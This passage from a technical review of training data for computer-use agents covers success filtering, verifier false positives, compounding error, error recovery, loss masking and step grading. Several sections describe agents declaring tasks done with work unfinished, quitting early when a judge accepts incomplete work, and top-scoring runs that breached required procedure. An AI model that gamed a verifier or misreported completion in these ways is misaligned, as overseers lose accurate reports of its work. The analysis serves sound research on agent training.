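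Their experiments included a version of the board game Connect Four in which the opponent neglects the rightmost column 20% of the time. An agent can win quickly by stacking pieces there, but only if the opponent fails to block it. In a simplified version of the number puzzle 2048, a model that imitated high-scoring runs won at most 57% of the time, and training it on twenty times as much data made no difference. Their own method won 81% of the time. It groups runs so that a run's group does not depend on luck, for example by grouping all runs that took the same action, and labels each run with its group's average score.

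A developer of computer-use agents could do something similar by grouping attempts by route and counting both failures and successes. This would take little extra work, since the failed attempts already exist. But eight attempts at the PDF task include only 2.4 unchecked ones on average, which is too few to distinguish a route that succeeds 60% of the time from one that succeeds 95% of the time, so the developer would have to pool attempts from similar tasks.

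Success filtering itself isn't harmful. Russo (2026) proves in *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement* that an agent that exactly imitates all successful runs succeeds at least as often as the original agent. The relative gain from a single decision equals the variance of success rates across the available choices, divided by the square of the average success rate. For the choice between the two PDF routes, the relative gain is 3.6%, which matches the rise in success rate from 84.5% to 87.5%.

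The proof covers only selection by success. Russo warns that selecting for a higher score than success requires can increase the gain but may pull the model away from the true objective. Selecting by length carries a similar risk.

Reinforcement learning with a length penalty is less prone to this problem because failures lower a route's average reward, whereas a filter that keeps only the shortest success discards them. With Xu and colleagues' length penalty at half strength, the checking route would earn 0.95 × 0.875 = 0.83 on average, and the unchecked route 0.60. At full strength, the checking route would still be ahead, 0.71 to 0.60.

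### How much results vary between attempts

The luck argument matters only if agents often succeed on one attempt at a task and fail on the next. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe et al., 2026) measured this on OSWorld. One agent, Agent S3 running on GPT-5, completed about 78% of tasks at least once in ten attempts, but only about 36% in all ten (the paper's Pass^10 measure). It therefore failed at least once on more than half of the tasks it could solve.

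The team then tried to find out where the variation came from, using three attempts per task:

| Model | Single attempt | All three | All three, with cosmetic changes | All three, with clearer instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 70.2% | 61.2% | 55.7% | 67.3% |
| GPT-5 (Agent S3) | 57.6% | 45.4% | 41.6% | 57.6% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 50.8% | 35.7% | 35.5% | 38.2% |

In the cosmetic-changes column, two of the three attempts ran in an environment that looked different but worked the same way. The drop was statistically significant for Claude. The last column shows that part of the luck is in guessing what an ambiguous instruction means. When the agent guesses correctly, its run enters the training data as a success, with no sign that the instruction could be read another way.

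Turning off the randomness in the model's choice of words did not make agents reliable. It raised the share of tasks completed in all three attempts for two smaller models and lowered it for a third model. Wang and colleagues found similar instability in one of their own models, which completed 20.1% of OSWorld tasks on a single attempt and 38.6% at least once in 16 attempts. The randomness was off in those runs too, and the starting states had only minor differences, such as the system date.

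They traced the variation between runs to three causes: the agent chose different solutions, it made small slips such as forgetting to click "Save", and slow networks or CAPTCHA tests changed the environment.

More recent agents still vary a great deal from run to run. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026) ran agents 20 times on each of 507 business-workflow tasks. Kimi K3 completed 93.9% of the tasks at least once, more than any other model, but only 17.6% every time. Claude Opus 5 had the highest share of tasks completed in all 20 attempts, at 47.5%. *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (Sediqin, Dalmia and colleagues, 2026) ran agents five times on each of a set of professional tasks. Depending on the agent, the results of 18% to 46% of tasks moved between pass, partial credit and fail. The paper describes a pass that holds in only one of five runs as luck rather than competence.

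These figures show how much selection could favor lucky runs, but they don't show that the lucky runs are the short ones. Testing that would require success rates for each route, which none of these studies reports.

### Runs that pass with the work unfinished

A success verifier can also pass a run that never completed the task, and skipping steps tends to make a run shorter. An agent that changes a setting but doesn't click "Save" uses one action fewer than an agent that does. If the new setting is visible on the screen, a verifier that checks only screenshots may pass both runs, and the length rule then picks the incomplete one.

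*VeriCUA* (Sun, Yu and colleagues, 2026) lists unsaved edits, operations that fail without a warning and partly completed instructions as typical false positives, where a failed run is judged successful. On OSWorld, a model that judged from the recorded observations passed 27.9% of failed runs, and model-written checking programs passed 25.9%. The paper's own verifier, which explores the computer after the run and reads files as well as the screen, passed only 13.9%, but it reached a firm verdict on only 78% of runs.

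Selecting the shortest run can magnify such errors. Suppose half of an agent's runs complete the task and the other half are shorter because they omit the last step. The verifier passes every complete run and 14% of the incomplete ones. Success filtering would produce a dataset in which 12% of the runs are incomplete. Keeping only the shortest passing run from each group of eight would raise that to 44%. If the verifier passed only 1% of incomplete runs, the figures would be 1% and 4%. This is a worst case, since many failed runs are long, but it shows that shortest-success filtering needs a much more accurate verifier than success filtering does.

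Long tasks are harder to judge accurately. In *AgentHorizon*, Lù, Vattikonda and colleagues (2026) tested judges on recordings of people doing desktop tasks, with a median length of 121 steps. They created failures by pairing a recording with the instruction for a closely related task. In one, the instruction asked for a triangle in a logo, but the person in the recording used a pentagon, then recoloured and exported it. On the harder part of the test, the best judge accepted 10% of the mismatched runs and rejected 28% of the valid ones.

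A stricter judge can reject more good runs. When Rosset and colleagues switched the older WebVoyager judge to a stronger model, its false positives on one dataset fell from 45% to 10%, but the share of good runs it rejected rose from 24% to 44%. Human annotators miss failures too. After reading the explanations for the verdicts of the team's verifier, they changed 16.6% of their judgements about outcomes, nearly always from success to failure.

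Even an accurate verifier usually doesn't favor a run for including a check. *OS-Themis* (2026) instructs its judge not to fail a task solely because the agent omitted a verification step, provided the evidence shows that the work was correct. That is sensible for deciding whether the task is done, but if runs A and B both pass, only their length determines which one is kept.

*Willful Disobedience* (2026) examined 58 runs with perfect scores on a test that compares the final database and message with the right answer, and found that 48 of them breached the required procedure. Many breaches were trivial, such as writing to the user and calling a tool in the same message, but the test also doesn't check whether the agent verified its work after acting.

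### Stopping early

The extreme case of a short run is one in which the agent gives up or declares success too soon. Shi, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *MobileGUI-RL*, added a penalty for this when they trained phone agents by reinforcement learning. A successful run earned less the longer it took. A failed run received

$$-\beta\left(1-\frac{T}{T_{\max}}\right)$$

where *T* is the number of steps taken, *T*<sub>max</sub> is the limit of 25 steps, and *β* is the largest possible penalty. A failure after five steps therefore cost 0.8*β*, and a failure at the limit cost nothing.

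Shi and colleagues use such a penalty because agents that rarely receive a reward learn to give up on difficult tasks, not to counter the pressure to be brief. Under their rule, any success earns more than any failure, so the preference for short runs can't by itself make quitting worthwhile. Quitting can become worthwhile if the judge sometimes passes unfinished work, because the agent then earns a higher reward for stopping sooner. Their judge was a vision-language model that was given only the last few screenshots. The penalty applies only to runs that the judge fails, so it doesn't discourage an agent from stopping early when the screen makes the task look finished.

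The experiment is also evidence against any claim that preferring short runs must lower success. When the team replaced the whole scheme with a plain reward of 1 or 0, the larger model's score on AndroidWorld fell from 44.8% to 35.5%, and the smaller model's from 30.0% to 23.5%. This change removed both the length preference and the early-exit penalty, so the result doesn't show how much each one mattered. Shi and colleagues attribute part of the benefit to tasks on which every attempt succeeds, where the agent would learn nothing from a plain reward.

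### What it costs to find the shortest reliable run

Even if some short runs succeed by luck, developers can still favor short demonstrations by looking for the shortest reliable route, which may be longer than the shortest run that succeeded once. The replay row in the worked example shows that this can work, but it requires many extra attempts.

If a developer starts with the shortest candidate and drops it at its first failure, requiring three successful replays adds about five attempts per task to the original eight. Replaying every successful candidate three times would add about 20. Three successes are weak evidence, since a route that works only 60% of the time passes all three more than a fifth of the time. Six in a row would rule out such a route with 95% confidence, but it takes 59 in a row to show with the same confidence that a route works at least 95% of the time. Few developers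 could replay every demonstration that many times if each run takes an agent an hour.

Replays can measure the value of checking only if an agent follows the route and responds to what it sees. A program that repeats the recorded clicks of run B will open the Reports folder but won't react if the PDF is missing, so the check will appear useless. Conditions should also vary between replays. An export may work every time from one saved snapshot of the machine, then fail on a user's computer where the folder is read-only. The drop that Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues measured after purely cosmetic changes suggests that replays in an identical environment overstate reliability. Some tasks on live websites, such as buying a ticket or sending an email, can't be repeated freely.

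An agent can also learn from several attempts at once. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues had a model compare successful and failed attempts at a task and write a plan for later attempts. After two rounds, GPT-5 completed 65.1% of tasks in all three attempts, up from 57.6% with clearer instructions alone. Claude's rate fell from 67.3% to 66.2%. The team suspects that Claude's plans were incomplete because it often solves tasks with code, whose effects don't show on the screen.

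An approach that takes fewer resources is to set a minimum standard for efficiency instead of choosing the shortest run. *Fara-1.5* (2026) has a model look for loops and unnecessary actions and rate each run's efficiency from 1 to 5. A run enters the training data if it scores at least 4 and passes separate checks on success and on consulting the user where necessary. This removes runs with long loops without rewarding an agent for saving the last two steps. As long as the judge doesn't count looking in the folder as unnecessary, runs A and B would both pass, in the same proportions as under success filtering.

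## What does an agent fail to learn from short, clean runs?

A short, completely reliable route can still leave a gap in what an agent learns. Suppose a developer uses run A, which works every time, as the only demonstration of the PDF task. If the agent later clicks "Close" instead of "Export As", the spreadsheet disappears, and the agent faces a screen that no demonstration of this task shows. This is an off-path state, a situation that the agent reaches through its own mistakes and that clean demonstrations never include. The agent's next action depends on habits from other tasks and from its earlier training. If those habits don't fit, it makes another mistake and may reach an even less familiar screen, a problem researchers call compounding error.

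### How much one mistake can cost

Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed that the cost of compounding error can grow with the square of a task's length. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2011), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, state the bound as

$$J(\hat\pi) \le J(\pi^*) + T^2\varepsilon$$

*J* is the expected total cost of a task with *T* steps, where each step costs between 0 and 1. *π*\* is the demonstrator and *π̂* is the imitator. *ε* is the imitator's error rate, the probability that it chooses a different action from the demonstrator, averaged over the situations the demonstrator visits. With an error rate of 1%, the extra cost can be as high as 4 on a 20-step task and 1 on a 10-step task.

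The loss grows this fast because a longer task has more steps at which the first mistake can happen and more steps left for it to spoil. If every step from the first mistake onwards adds 1 to the loss, the expected loss is 1.97 on the 20-step task and 0.53 on the 10-step one, about half the bound in each case. If mistakes didn't affect later steps, the expected losses would be 0.2 and 0.1.

The bound therefore supports using short runs, but *ε* covers only situations that appear in the demonstrations. A model can have a very low *ε* and still be unable to reopen a closed spreadsheet.

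Ross and colleagues also give a bound for tasks in which mistakes are repairable:

$$J(\hat\pi) \le J(\pi^*) + uT\varepsilon'$$

Here *u* is the most extra cost a single wrong action can add if the demonstrator takes over right after it, and *ε′* is the imitator's error rate in the situations it reaches itself. In run C, the wrong click and its repair added five steps. If no mistake ever added more than five, an error rate of 1% would limit the extra cost to 1 step on the 20-step task and 0.5 on the 10-step one. This limit grows in proportion to the task's length instead of its square.

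This better bound requires the imitator to act well after its own mistakes, and clean runs contain no examples of that. DAgger, the algorithm Ross and colleagues propose, gets such examples by asking an expert for the right action in situations the imitator has reached.

### Shorter runs or better repairs

A rough calculation shows how the two effects compare. Suppose an agent makes a mistake on 1% of its steps, mistakes are independent, and any mistake that it doesn't repair ruins the task. Its success rate then depends on the length of the task and on the share of mistakes that it repairs:

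| Steps in the task | Repairs none | Repairs half | Repairs 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90% | 95% | 99% |
| 20 | 82% | 90% | 98% |
| 100 | 37% | 61% | 90% |

Under these assumptions, removing a given share of a task's steps raises success about as much as learning to repair the same share of mistakes. On a 100-step task, cutting 30% of the steps, roughly the share that Zhao and colleagues pruned, would raise success from 37% to about 50%, and so would learning to repair 30% of mistakes.

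Removing detours can't shorten a workflow below the number of steps it needs, though, and strong agents already take about 80 steps on the long workflows of OSWorld 2.0. Repair has more room to improve, so it probably matters more as tasks get longer. The calculation somewhat overstates the benefit of repair because it ignores the extra steps that repairs take. It also assumes mistakes are spread evenly across steps, when they probably cluster on a few difficult ones.

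### When length stops mattering

The strongest theoretical reply is Foster, Block and Misra's *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (2024). Ross and Bagnell's bound limits how much worse than the demonstrator an imitator with a given error rate can perform. Foster and colleagues ask how low that error rate gets after training on *n* demonstrations. They analyse the logarithmic loss, which computer-use agents also minimize in behaviour cloning. Because this loss adds up over all the steps of a run, they can limit the chance that the imitator departs from the demonstrator anywhere in the run.

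For a demonstrator that always does the same thing in the same situation, the gap between demonstrator and imitator is at most proportional to the following, where *H* is the number of steps:

| | One model for every step | A separate model for each step |
|---|---|---|
| Total reward stays in a fixed range | 1/*n* | *H*/*n* |
| Every step can earn a reward | *H*/*n* | *H*²/*n* |

Each entry also includes a factor for the number of candidate models that training chooses between. A computer-use agent is one model that handles every step, and a verifier usually gives one pass or fail for the whole task. This setup belongs in the top left cell, where the entry does not depend on task length. A 100-step task would then need no more demonstrations than a 10-step one, as long as the set of candidate models is no more complex.

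Foster and colleagues tested whether imitation gets worse on longer tasks, using a simulated walking robot and an Atari game. With the same number of demonstrations, the gap between the learner and the expert did not grow as the task got longer. Length also made little difference in simplified experiments on text generation, though those results were less clear-cut. They also proved that, without further assumptions about the candidate models, letting the learner ask an expert for corrections can't improve on plain imitation. These findings count against the claim that imitating clean runs must fail on long tasks.

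Computer-use training doesn't meet all of the conditions, however. One condition is that at least one candidate model can reproduce the demonstrator exactly. But a person may pick a folder because of something they remember from yesterday, and no model can reproduce that choice from the screenshot. The demonstrator should also be consistent. If the demonstrator's choices vary and every step can earn a reward, the gap can again grow with the square of the length.

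Shortest-success filtering makes the data more consistent, since it leaves one route per task. But it also drops the attempts in which that same route failed. This violates another condition, that the data must come from running the demonstrator and recording what happened.

Even where the theorem applies, it only limits how often an agent leaves the demonstrated path. If a trained agent still has a 10% chance of leaving the path during a run, it needs to know what to do when that happens. Foster and colleagues expect expert corrections to help in practice, and they describe the usual theoretical assumptions as too coarse to explain why.

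### Agents that inherit a mistake

Experiments can measure how agents act after a mistake by starting them partway through a run that has already gone wrong. *Recovering Policy-Induced Errors* (Bu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) does this with a test called GUI-RobustEval, built from failed OSWorld runs by 12 agents. Human experts found the action that caused each failure and corrected any unrelated mistakes before it. The test system replays the run through the wrong action, continues for a set number of steps, and then hands control and the history so far to the agent under test, which has to finish the task. The 1,216 cases cover 11 types of error and four depths, where depth is the number of steps after the wrong action.

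The table shows success rates at each depth. The last column gives the share of cases in which the agent recognized, in its first response after taking over, that something had gone wrong.

| Agent | Depth 0 | Depth 1 | Depth 3 | Depth 5 | Noticed the error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-Plus | 55.1% | 46.1% | 36.9% | 33.5% | 65.4% |
| GPT-5.1 with Jedi-7B | 55.8% | 44.2% | 32.2% | 29.1% | 34.6% |
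| OpenCUA-32B | 45.5% | 37.2% | 28.6% | 25.9% | 50.3% |
| GUI-Owl-7B | 28.7% | 15.6% | 8.1% | 10.4% | 5.9% |
| GPT-5.1 | 23.4% | 16.5% | 13.1% | 11.2% | 33.9% |

OpenCUA-32B's success rate fell from 45.5% at depth 0 to 25.9% at depth 5, a relative drop of 43% (the paper prints 53%). The paper defines depth 0 in two ways. In the description of how the team built the test, depth 0 comes right after the wrong action, so the drop would measure the effect of taking over five steps later. In the description of the experiments, depth 0 contains only correct steps, so the drop would measure the full effect of inheriting a mistake. The first definition fits better, because the team includes depth 0 in its average success rate after errors.

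Comparing depths 1 and 5 avoids the problem, because the mistake is present in both. OpenCUA-32B's success rate fell from 37.2% at depth 1 to 25.9% at depth 5, so taking control four steps later lost it about three in ten of its successes. The step limit may explain a small part of the drop, because inherited steps count towards the 50 allowed in each run. Bu and colleagues think that the computer's state moves further from the goal as depth increases and that the inherited history misleads the agent.

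An agent can notice a mistake and still fail to repair it. GPT-5.1 noticed about a third of the errors both alone and with Jedi-7B, a small model that turns its plans into exact screen positions. It succeeded more than twice as often with Jedi-7B, so many of its failures when working alone probably came from carrying out the repair badly. An agent can also succeed without noticing the error at once. GUI-Owl-7B noticed the error immediately in only 5.9% of cases but completed 8% to 29% of tasks, depending on the depth. It may have noticed some errors later or happened to take a route that avoided them.

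These results show that current agents do poorly off the path, but not that clean demonstrations are the cause. Every agent in the test did worse at greater depths, whatever its training. OpenCUA-32B is also a poor example of an agent trained on clean runs, because Wang and colleagues accepted human recordings that contained mistakes.

### Mistakes that take time to show

Some kinds of error were much harder to recover from than others. Averaged over five agents, the success rate was 45% after a typing error and 43% after a click on the wrong button or menu item. It was 17% when the earlier agent had misunderstood the goal, 13% when it had worked on the wrong file, slide or range of cells, and 11% when it had failed to stop after finishing. The last type had only 13 base runs.

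A wrong click often shows on the next screenshot, but harder errors can stay hidden for longer. In one case, an agent had to save processor statistics to a file on the desktop but left the desktop folder out of the command, and the file went into the user's home folder instead. A command like this normally runs without an error message, so the agent would have to check the desktop to find the problem.

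Bu and colleagues then compared the agents' mistakes with those in three training datasets: AgentTrek, OpenCUA's human recordings, and GUI-Reflection, which was made to teach agents to correct themselves. The mistakes in the datasets were mostly simple slips in carrying out an action and errors that people often make, and most were visible immediately. The agents more often misread the state of the task or planned badly, and several steps could pass before anyone could identify the error from the recording. The team went on to generate training runs with errors like the agents'.

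None of the three datasets was built by keeping only the shortest successful runs, so the shortage exists even without that filter. The filter would probably make it worse. If an agent notices a wrong click at once, undoing it may add only two steps, and the run might still be the shortest success for a difficult task. An error that the agent notices five steps later adds those five steps plus the repair. Selecting by length therefore tends to remove examples of late discovery first, and these are already scarce.

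### Returning to an earlier state

Bang, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Recovery*, tested the narrower skill of putting the computer back exactly as it was before a mistake. They collected successful runs from each agent and kept those that succeeded again in three replays. At a chosen step, a copy of the same model deliberately took a wrong action, and the agent under test then had a limited number of steps to recover. A recovery counted only if the screen almost exactly matched the one before the mistake and replaying the rest of the original run from there still completed the task.

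EvoCUA-32B, the strongest open model in the study, restored the earlier state in under 1% of cases when it was not told to. In a further test with more cases and different step limits, its rate ranged from 0.9% to 2%. Telling agents to go back and showing them a screenshot of the target raised the recovery rate by an average of 17.86 percentage points across agents and two operating systems, so they had much of the ability but did not use it without instruction.

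These numbers probably understate how well agents cope with mistakes. An agent often doesn't need to restore an earlier screen to complete a task, but one that works around the error scores zero on this test. So does an agent that undoes the error and then carries on, because its final screen no longer matches. That could explain why, in the unprompted results, Claude Sonnet 4.6 recovered 27% of the time with a limit of two steps but only 6% with a limit of ten.

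The general-purpose models Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Qwen3.5-9B gained a lot from explicit instruction, while EvoCUA-32B and UI-TARS-1.5-7B, which were trained specifically for computer use, gained much less. Bang and colleagues suggest that extensive training on runs that only move forward may have weakened the specialized models' ability to go back.

The comparison can't establish this, though it is plausible. The models differ in size, base model and much of their other training. Specialist training may also have made the specialists worse at following any unusual instruction, such as "restore this screen". The test cases differed too, because each agent faced mistakes planted in its own successful runs. The team didn't compare a specialist with its own base model or measure how many repairs the specialists' training data contained.

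Some of the paper's own results point the other way:

| Agent | Unprompted recovery, up to 5 steps | Unprompted recovery, up to 10 steps |
|---|---|---|
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 12.3% | 7.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 8.8% | 6.4% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 6.1% | 5.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 5.8% | 5.2% |
| EvoCUA-32B | 0.9% | 1.4% |

With these limits, UI-TARS did better than all three general-purpose models. The two specialists also responded very differently to instruction. Across the settings of the short test, UI-TARS restored the earlier state in 27% to 32% of cases and EvoCUA in 0% to 4%. If forward-only training were the main cause, the two specialists would probably be more alike, so EvoCUA's near-total failure may come from something specific to that model.

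Better recovery seems to help agents complete tasks. Bang and colleagues took 83 of EvoCUA's failed runs and restored an earlier state in each by replaying the actions up to that point. EvoCUA then succeeded more often than when it started over, especially when it had only one or two attempts. When models had to restore the earlier state themselves, Claude's success rate on whole tasks rose from 70.3% to 71.8% and EvoCUA's fell from 54.9% to 51.6%, changes about as large as the variation between runs.

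### How much variety helps

Keeping one short run per task also reduces variety, because it removes other valid routes along with the mistakes. It isn't clear, though, that more variety is always better.

Belkhale, Cui and Sadigh (2023), in *Data Quality in Imitation Learning*, define good data for training robots as data that keeps the imitator in situations like those in the demonstrations. They prove that the difference between the situations that imitator and demonstrator visit is at most

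$$\frac{1}{H}\sum_{t=0}^{H-1}(H-t)\,d_t$$

where *d<sub>t</sub>* measures the mismatch between their choices of action at step *t*, in the situations that the imitator reaches. Early mismatches count most because they affect everything that follows. If the mismatch is the same at every step, the bound is (*H* + 1)/2 times that mismatch, or 3.5 times for a six-step run and 4.5 times for an eight-step run.

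This supports short demonstrations, as long as speed does not make the individual actions harder to predict. Run A keeps its advantage only while its mismatch per step is less than 29% higher than run B's. For example, a fast user might type a long folder path from memory, where a slower user would click through folders whose names are visible on the screen. The fast user's run is shorter but would be harder for the model to learn.

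Belkhale and colleagues also found that robots trained on a wider range of situations didn't always perform better. In several sets of human demonstrations, robots did worse when people acted less consistently in the same situation. With limited data, more variety can leave only a few examples of each situation. This suggests that someone choosing which repairs to keep may do better with several examples of a common mistake than with single examples of many rare ones.

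A robot experiment shows that a model can fail completely when its demonstrations lack variety. *Agentic-Teacher* (Teng, Xie and colleagues, 2026) uses an AI agent to write programs that control a simulated robot arm, then uses the successful runs as demonstrations for another model. The programs move the arm smoothly and in nearly the same way each time. A model trained on the raw runs succeeded in 0% of trials.

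The team then reran the programs with small random disturbances added to the arm's movements. The programs could correct for the disturbances because they read the robot's observations as they ran. Training on the runs that still succeeded gave a success rate of 81%. Removing moments when the arm was idle raised it to 89%, and discarding runs that fitted the original model poorly raised it to 95%.

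Teng and colleagues think the raw runs covered too narrow a range of situations, so small errors led the robot into ones it hadn't been trained on. This fits the theory of compounding error, but they didn't test the explanation directly. The rise from 0% to 81% still shows that successful demonstrations can be useless for training, even when a program can produce as many as a developer wants.

The result may not carry over fully to desktop software. A robot arm drifts a little at every step, and a slightly different position usually needs a slightly different movement. On a desktop, a click that lands three pixels off normally has the same effect, but a click on the neighbouring menu item can close the file. Random disturbances would therefore either change nothing or cause a sudden error, and few of those errors would resemble the planning mistakes that Bu and colleagues found.

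### Adding other actions to human runs

*Efficient Agent Training for Computer Use* (He, Jin and Liu, 2025) tries a different way of adding variety to desktop data. Two people recorded 312 Windows tasks in a day. For each step, the team showed Claude 3.7 Sonnet the recorded situation and had it propose nine other decisions, each with reasoning and an action. They then trained an agent called PC Agent-E on the resulting 27,000 examples, starting from the open model Qwen2.5-VL-72B.

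On a benchmark of 141 Windows tasks, the results were:

| Training data | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None (the base model) | 14.9% |
| 312 human runs | 17.2% |
| 3,120 complete runs by Claude | 26.2% |
| Human runs and 2,808 runs by Claude | 26.9% |
| Human runs with nine alternative decisions per step | 36.0% |

Training on one recorded route per task barely helped, but adding the alternatives more than doubled the success rate. PC Agent-E did slightly better than Claude 3.7 Sonnet itself, which completed 32.6% of the tasks.

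But variety is only one possible reason. The alternatives also made the dataset ten times larger and added a stronger model's reasoning about what to do next. Claude had written the reasoning for the human steps too, but only to explain actions the person had already taken. Training on Claude's complete runs partly controls for the amount of data, but He and colleagues seem to have used all of those runs, including any that failed, which would have put that method at a disadvantage.

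The alternatives don't teach recovery directly either. The team never carried them out, so nobody knows whether they would have worked, and the data doesn't include the resulting screens. Every example starts from a situation on the human's path. Even so, He and colleagues report that the trained agent was better at checking its work and correcting itself. It probably learned some of this from Claude's reasoning, so an agent can learn some repair habits from a dataset that contains no repaired mistakes.

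Belkhale and colleagues' warning about inconsistent actions may apply less to a language model. A simple robot controller trained on demonstrations in which some people pass an obstacle on the left and others on the right may average the two paths and steer into it. A language model can assign probability to several separate actions, and here each action came with its own reasoning. Belkhale and colleagues also note that models able to represent several options handle such data better.

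PC Agent-E had trouble recognizing when it was finished. Its success rate rose from 26.9% to 36.0% when the step limit increased from 15 to 30, but fell to 31.4% with a limit of 50. The agent sometimes completed a task, kept going and undid its own work. He et al. attribute this to the training data, in which more than 90% of the human runs had 15 steps or fewer. That can't be the whole explanation, because the base model wasn't trained on those runs and its success rate also fell, from 14.9% to 11.9%, a larger relative drop.

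## How can recorded mistakes be used without teaching them?

Run C contains the only repair among the four spreadsheet runs, but a model that imitates the whole run also learns to click "Close". Discarding the run would also discard the repair, so developers usually keep the run and train on only some of its steps.

### Keeping people's errors

Several earlier projects asked annotators for "gold" demonstrations, in which every step is correct. Wang and colleagues argue that this limits a model's ability to detect errors and recover from them. They consider an annotator's mistake useful as long as someone can identify it, so they accepted imperfect recordings and had Claude 3.7 Sonnet process them in three roles.

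As the "reflector", the model compares the screenshots before and after each action and checks the action's code and the reasoning written for it. If a step is wrong or redundant, the reflector explains why, and training ignores that step. If the step is correct, the reflector describes what it changed. As the "generator", the model writes the reasoning for each step. Its input includes the goal, the earlier actions and the reflector's comments on them, so its reasoning after a mistake can refer to that mistake. In run C, it might write that a wrong menu choice closed the spreadsheet and that the list of recent documents should bring it back. As the "summarizer", the model rewrites vague goals and scores each run for efficiency, difficulty and fit with its goal.

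Wang and colleagues tested the reflective reasoning by training a 7-billion-parameter model on about 17,000 recordings. The model completed 15.3% of OSWorld tasks, compared with 11.5% when trained with the shorter reasoning from an earlier project. They suspect that better self-correction explains the gain, but the reflective reasoning also contained more planning and more memory of earlier steps. The format of the reasoning can matter at least as much. In another of their tests, training on reasoning at three levels of detail instead of one raised success from 13.1% to 18.5%. Neither test compares training with and without the flagged steps, so neither measures the effect of leaving them out.

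Training on human recordings can also make an agent worse. The *ProCUA-SFT Technical Report*, which presents a competing synthetic dataset, reports that further training on the recordings released by Wang and colleagues cut the agent UI-TARS 7B's success rate on OSWorld from 26.3% to between 8% and 10%. The drop may come from a change of format rather than from the recorded mistakes. Agents differ in their action commands and style of reasoning, and an agent already trained in one format can perform worse when it has to learn another.

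### Loss masking, step by step

Leaving a step visible in the history while not training the model to reproduce it is called loss masking. It adds one factor to the behaviour-cloning loss:

$$L(\theta) = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} m_t \log p_\theta(a_t \mid x, h_t, o_t)$$

The mask *m<sub>t</sub>* is 1 for a step the model should learn to produce and 0 for a step it should only see. In run C, one of the 11 steps gets a zero:

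| Step | Recorded action | Mask |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Open the File menu | 1 |
| 2 | Click "Close" by mistake | 0 |
| 3–6 | Open the File menu, find the recent documents, reopen the spreadsheet, return to the File menu | 1 |
| 7–11 | Choose "Export As", choose PDF, type the folder and name, press Enter, declare the task done | 1 |

At step 2, the model receives the screenshot of the open File menu, but neither the click on "Close" nor the reasoning that led to it adds to the loss. At step 3, the screenshot shows the program without the spreadsheet, the history includes the click on "Close", and the model has to predict the start of the repair. Masking keeps the history accurate, so it avoids the mismatched screenshots that pruning can create.

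Suppose again that the data contains equal numbers of runs A, B and C. Without masking, an idealised model clicks "Close" a third of the time when it first opens the File menu. With masking, only runs A and B provide a target at that point, and in both it is "Export As", so the probability of clicking "Close" falls to zero. The model still learns from run C what to do if the spreadsheet disappears.

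A real model may keep some tendency to click "Close" from its earlier training. Masking a bad action doesn't directly lower its probability. The probability falls only when other examples make a better action more likely on a similar screen, so without such examples the mistake goes uncorrected.

Masking also depends on what counts as a bad step, and the reflector flags redundant steps as well as wrong ones. If it flags run B's visit to the Reports folder as redundant, the two checking actions stay in the history, but the model never learns to take them. The only training targets left for the step after the export come from runs A and C, in which the agent declares success immediately. For that decision, masking has the same effect as keeping only the shortest run.

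### Grading every step of a successful run

In the clearest test of masking, *WebSTAR* (He, Chawla and colleagues, 2025), an OpenAI agent attempted 1,326 tasks on live websites 16 times each. *WebSTAR* kept the roughly 13,300 runs that a model judged successful, which contained 267,000 steps. A second model, o4-mini, then graded each step from 0 to 10.

The grader checks whether each action helps with the task, using recent screenshots and an enlarged view of the spot where the agent acted. It then proposes three alternatives and predicts the likely result of each. The action loses points if any alternative would have been strictly better. A score of 0 means an irreversible error or certain failure, 5 means a partly correct or suboptimal action, and 10 means a clearly helpful action with no better option. Only steps that score above 5 contribute to the training loss.

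Fewer than half of the steps in the successful runs met this standard. The main comparison trained one 7-billion-parameter model on all 97,000 steps from a set of successful runs and another on only the 46,000 good ones. The second model averaged 39.6% success across ten websites, compared with 29.9% for the first, and did better on every site. Filtering also helped on a separately collected set of 200,000 steps, raising success on WebVoyager, a benchmark of tasks on live websites, from 27.0% to 38.4%. The team's best 7-billion-parameter model reached 47.0% on that benchmark, compared with 30.0% for UI-TARS-1.5-7B.

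Because both models in the main comparison learned from the same runs, the difference comes from which steps they imitated. This is good evidence that success filtering alone leaves many harmful steps in the data. The evidence is weaker for recovery. He, Chawla and colleagues argue that seeing bad steps in the history lets the agent learn how to recover, but they measured only overall success and didn't test a history with those steps removed. Their models also saw only the latest screenshot, so earlier mistakes appeared in the history only as text.

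The grader makes many errors. When people graded 100 steps, they agreed with it on 73. They considered 11 of the 47 steps it passed wrong, and 16 of the 53 it rejected right. The most common disagreement was over steps that explored without being wrong, which the grader judged more harshly than people did. It could easily do the same with opening a folder to check whether a file arrived, since reporting success at once looks like a better alternative when the file is there.

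A more lenient grader might lose fewer such steps at little cost. The team tried several cutoffs while keeping the amount of training data at 100,000 steps:

| Cutoff score | Success in one attempt | Success in at least one of four |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 29.7% | 53.7% |
| 4 | 40.2% | 64.9% |
| 5 | 43.3% | 64.2% |
| 6 | 41.3% | 64.2% |
| 8 | 42.5% | 62.7% |

Most of the benefit came from removing the worst steps. Raising the cutoff from 2 to 4 added more than ten points, and raising it beyond 5 added nothing. A developer who wants to keep exploratory steps could therefore choose a cutoff of 4 or 5 and lose little of the benefit.

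### Growing a tree of mistakes and repairs

Masking can only use the repairs already in the recordings, and people's mistakes differ from agents'. Bu and colleagues, who built the GUI-RobustEval test of inherited mistakes, also developed Robustness-driven Trajectory Synthesis (RoTS), a method for producing repairs of agents' errors.

For each task, an agent makes four attempts from the same starting state. The system joins the attempts into a tree, in which runs share a path until their actions differ. In each of the next 32 rounds, it can add one branch to a successful run and one to a failed run, for up to 68 runs per task.

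On the successful side, the system looks for states where the agent is likely to go wrong. It has the agent propose several next actions in each state, and a critic model estimates which are correct. The state with the highest fragility score becomes the starting point of a new branch:

$$f_i = (1-r_i) + c\sqrt{\frac{\ln(V_{p(i)}+1)}{V_i+1}}$$

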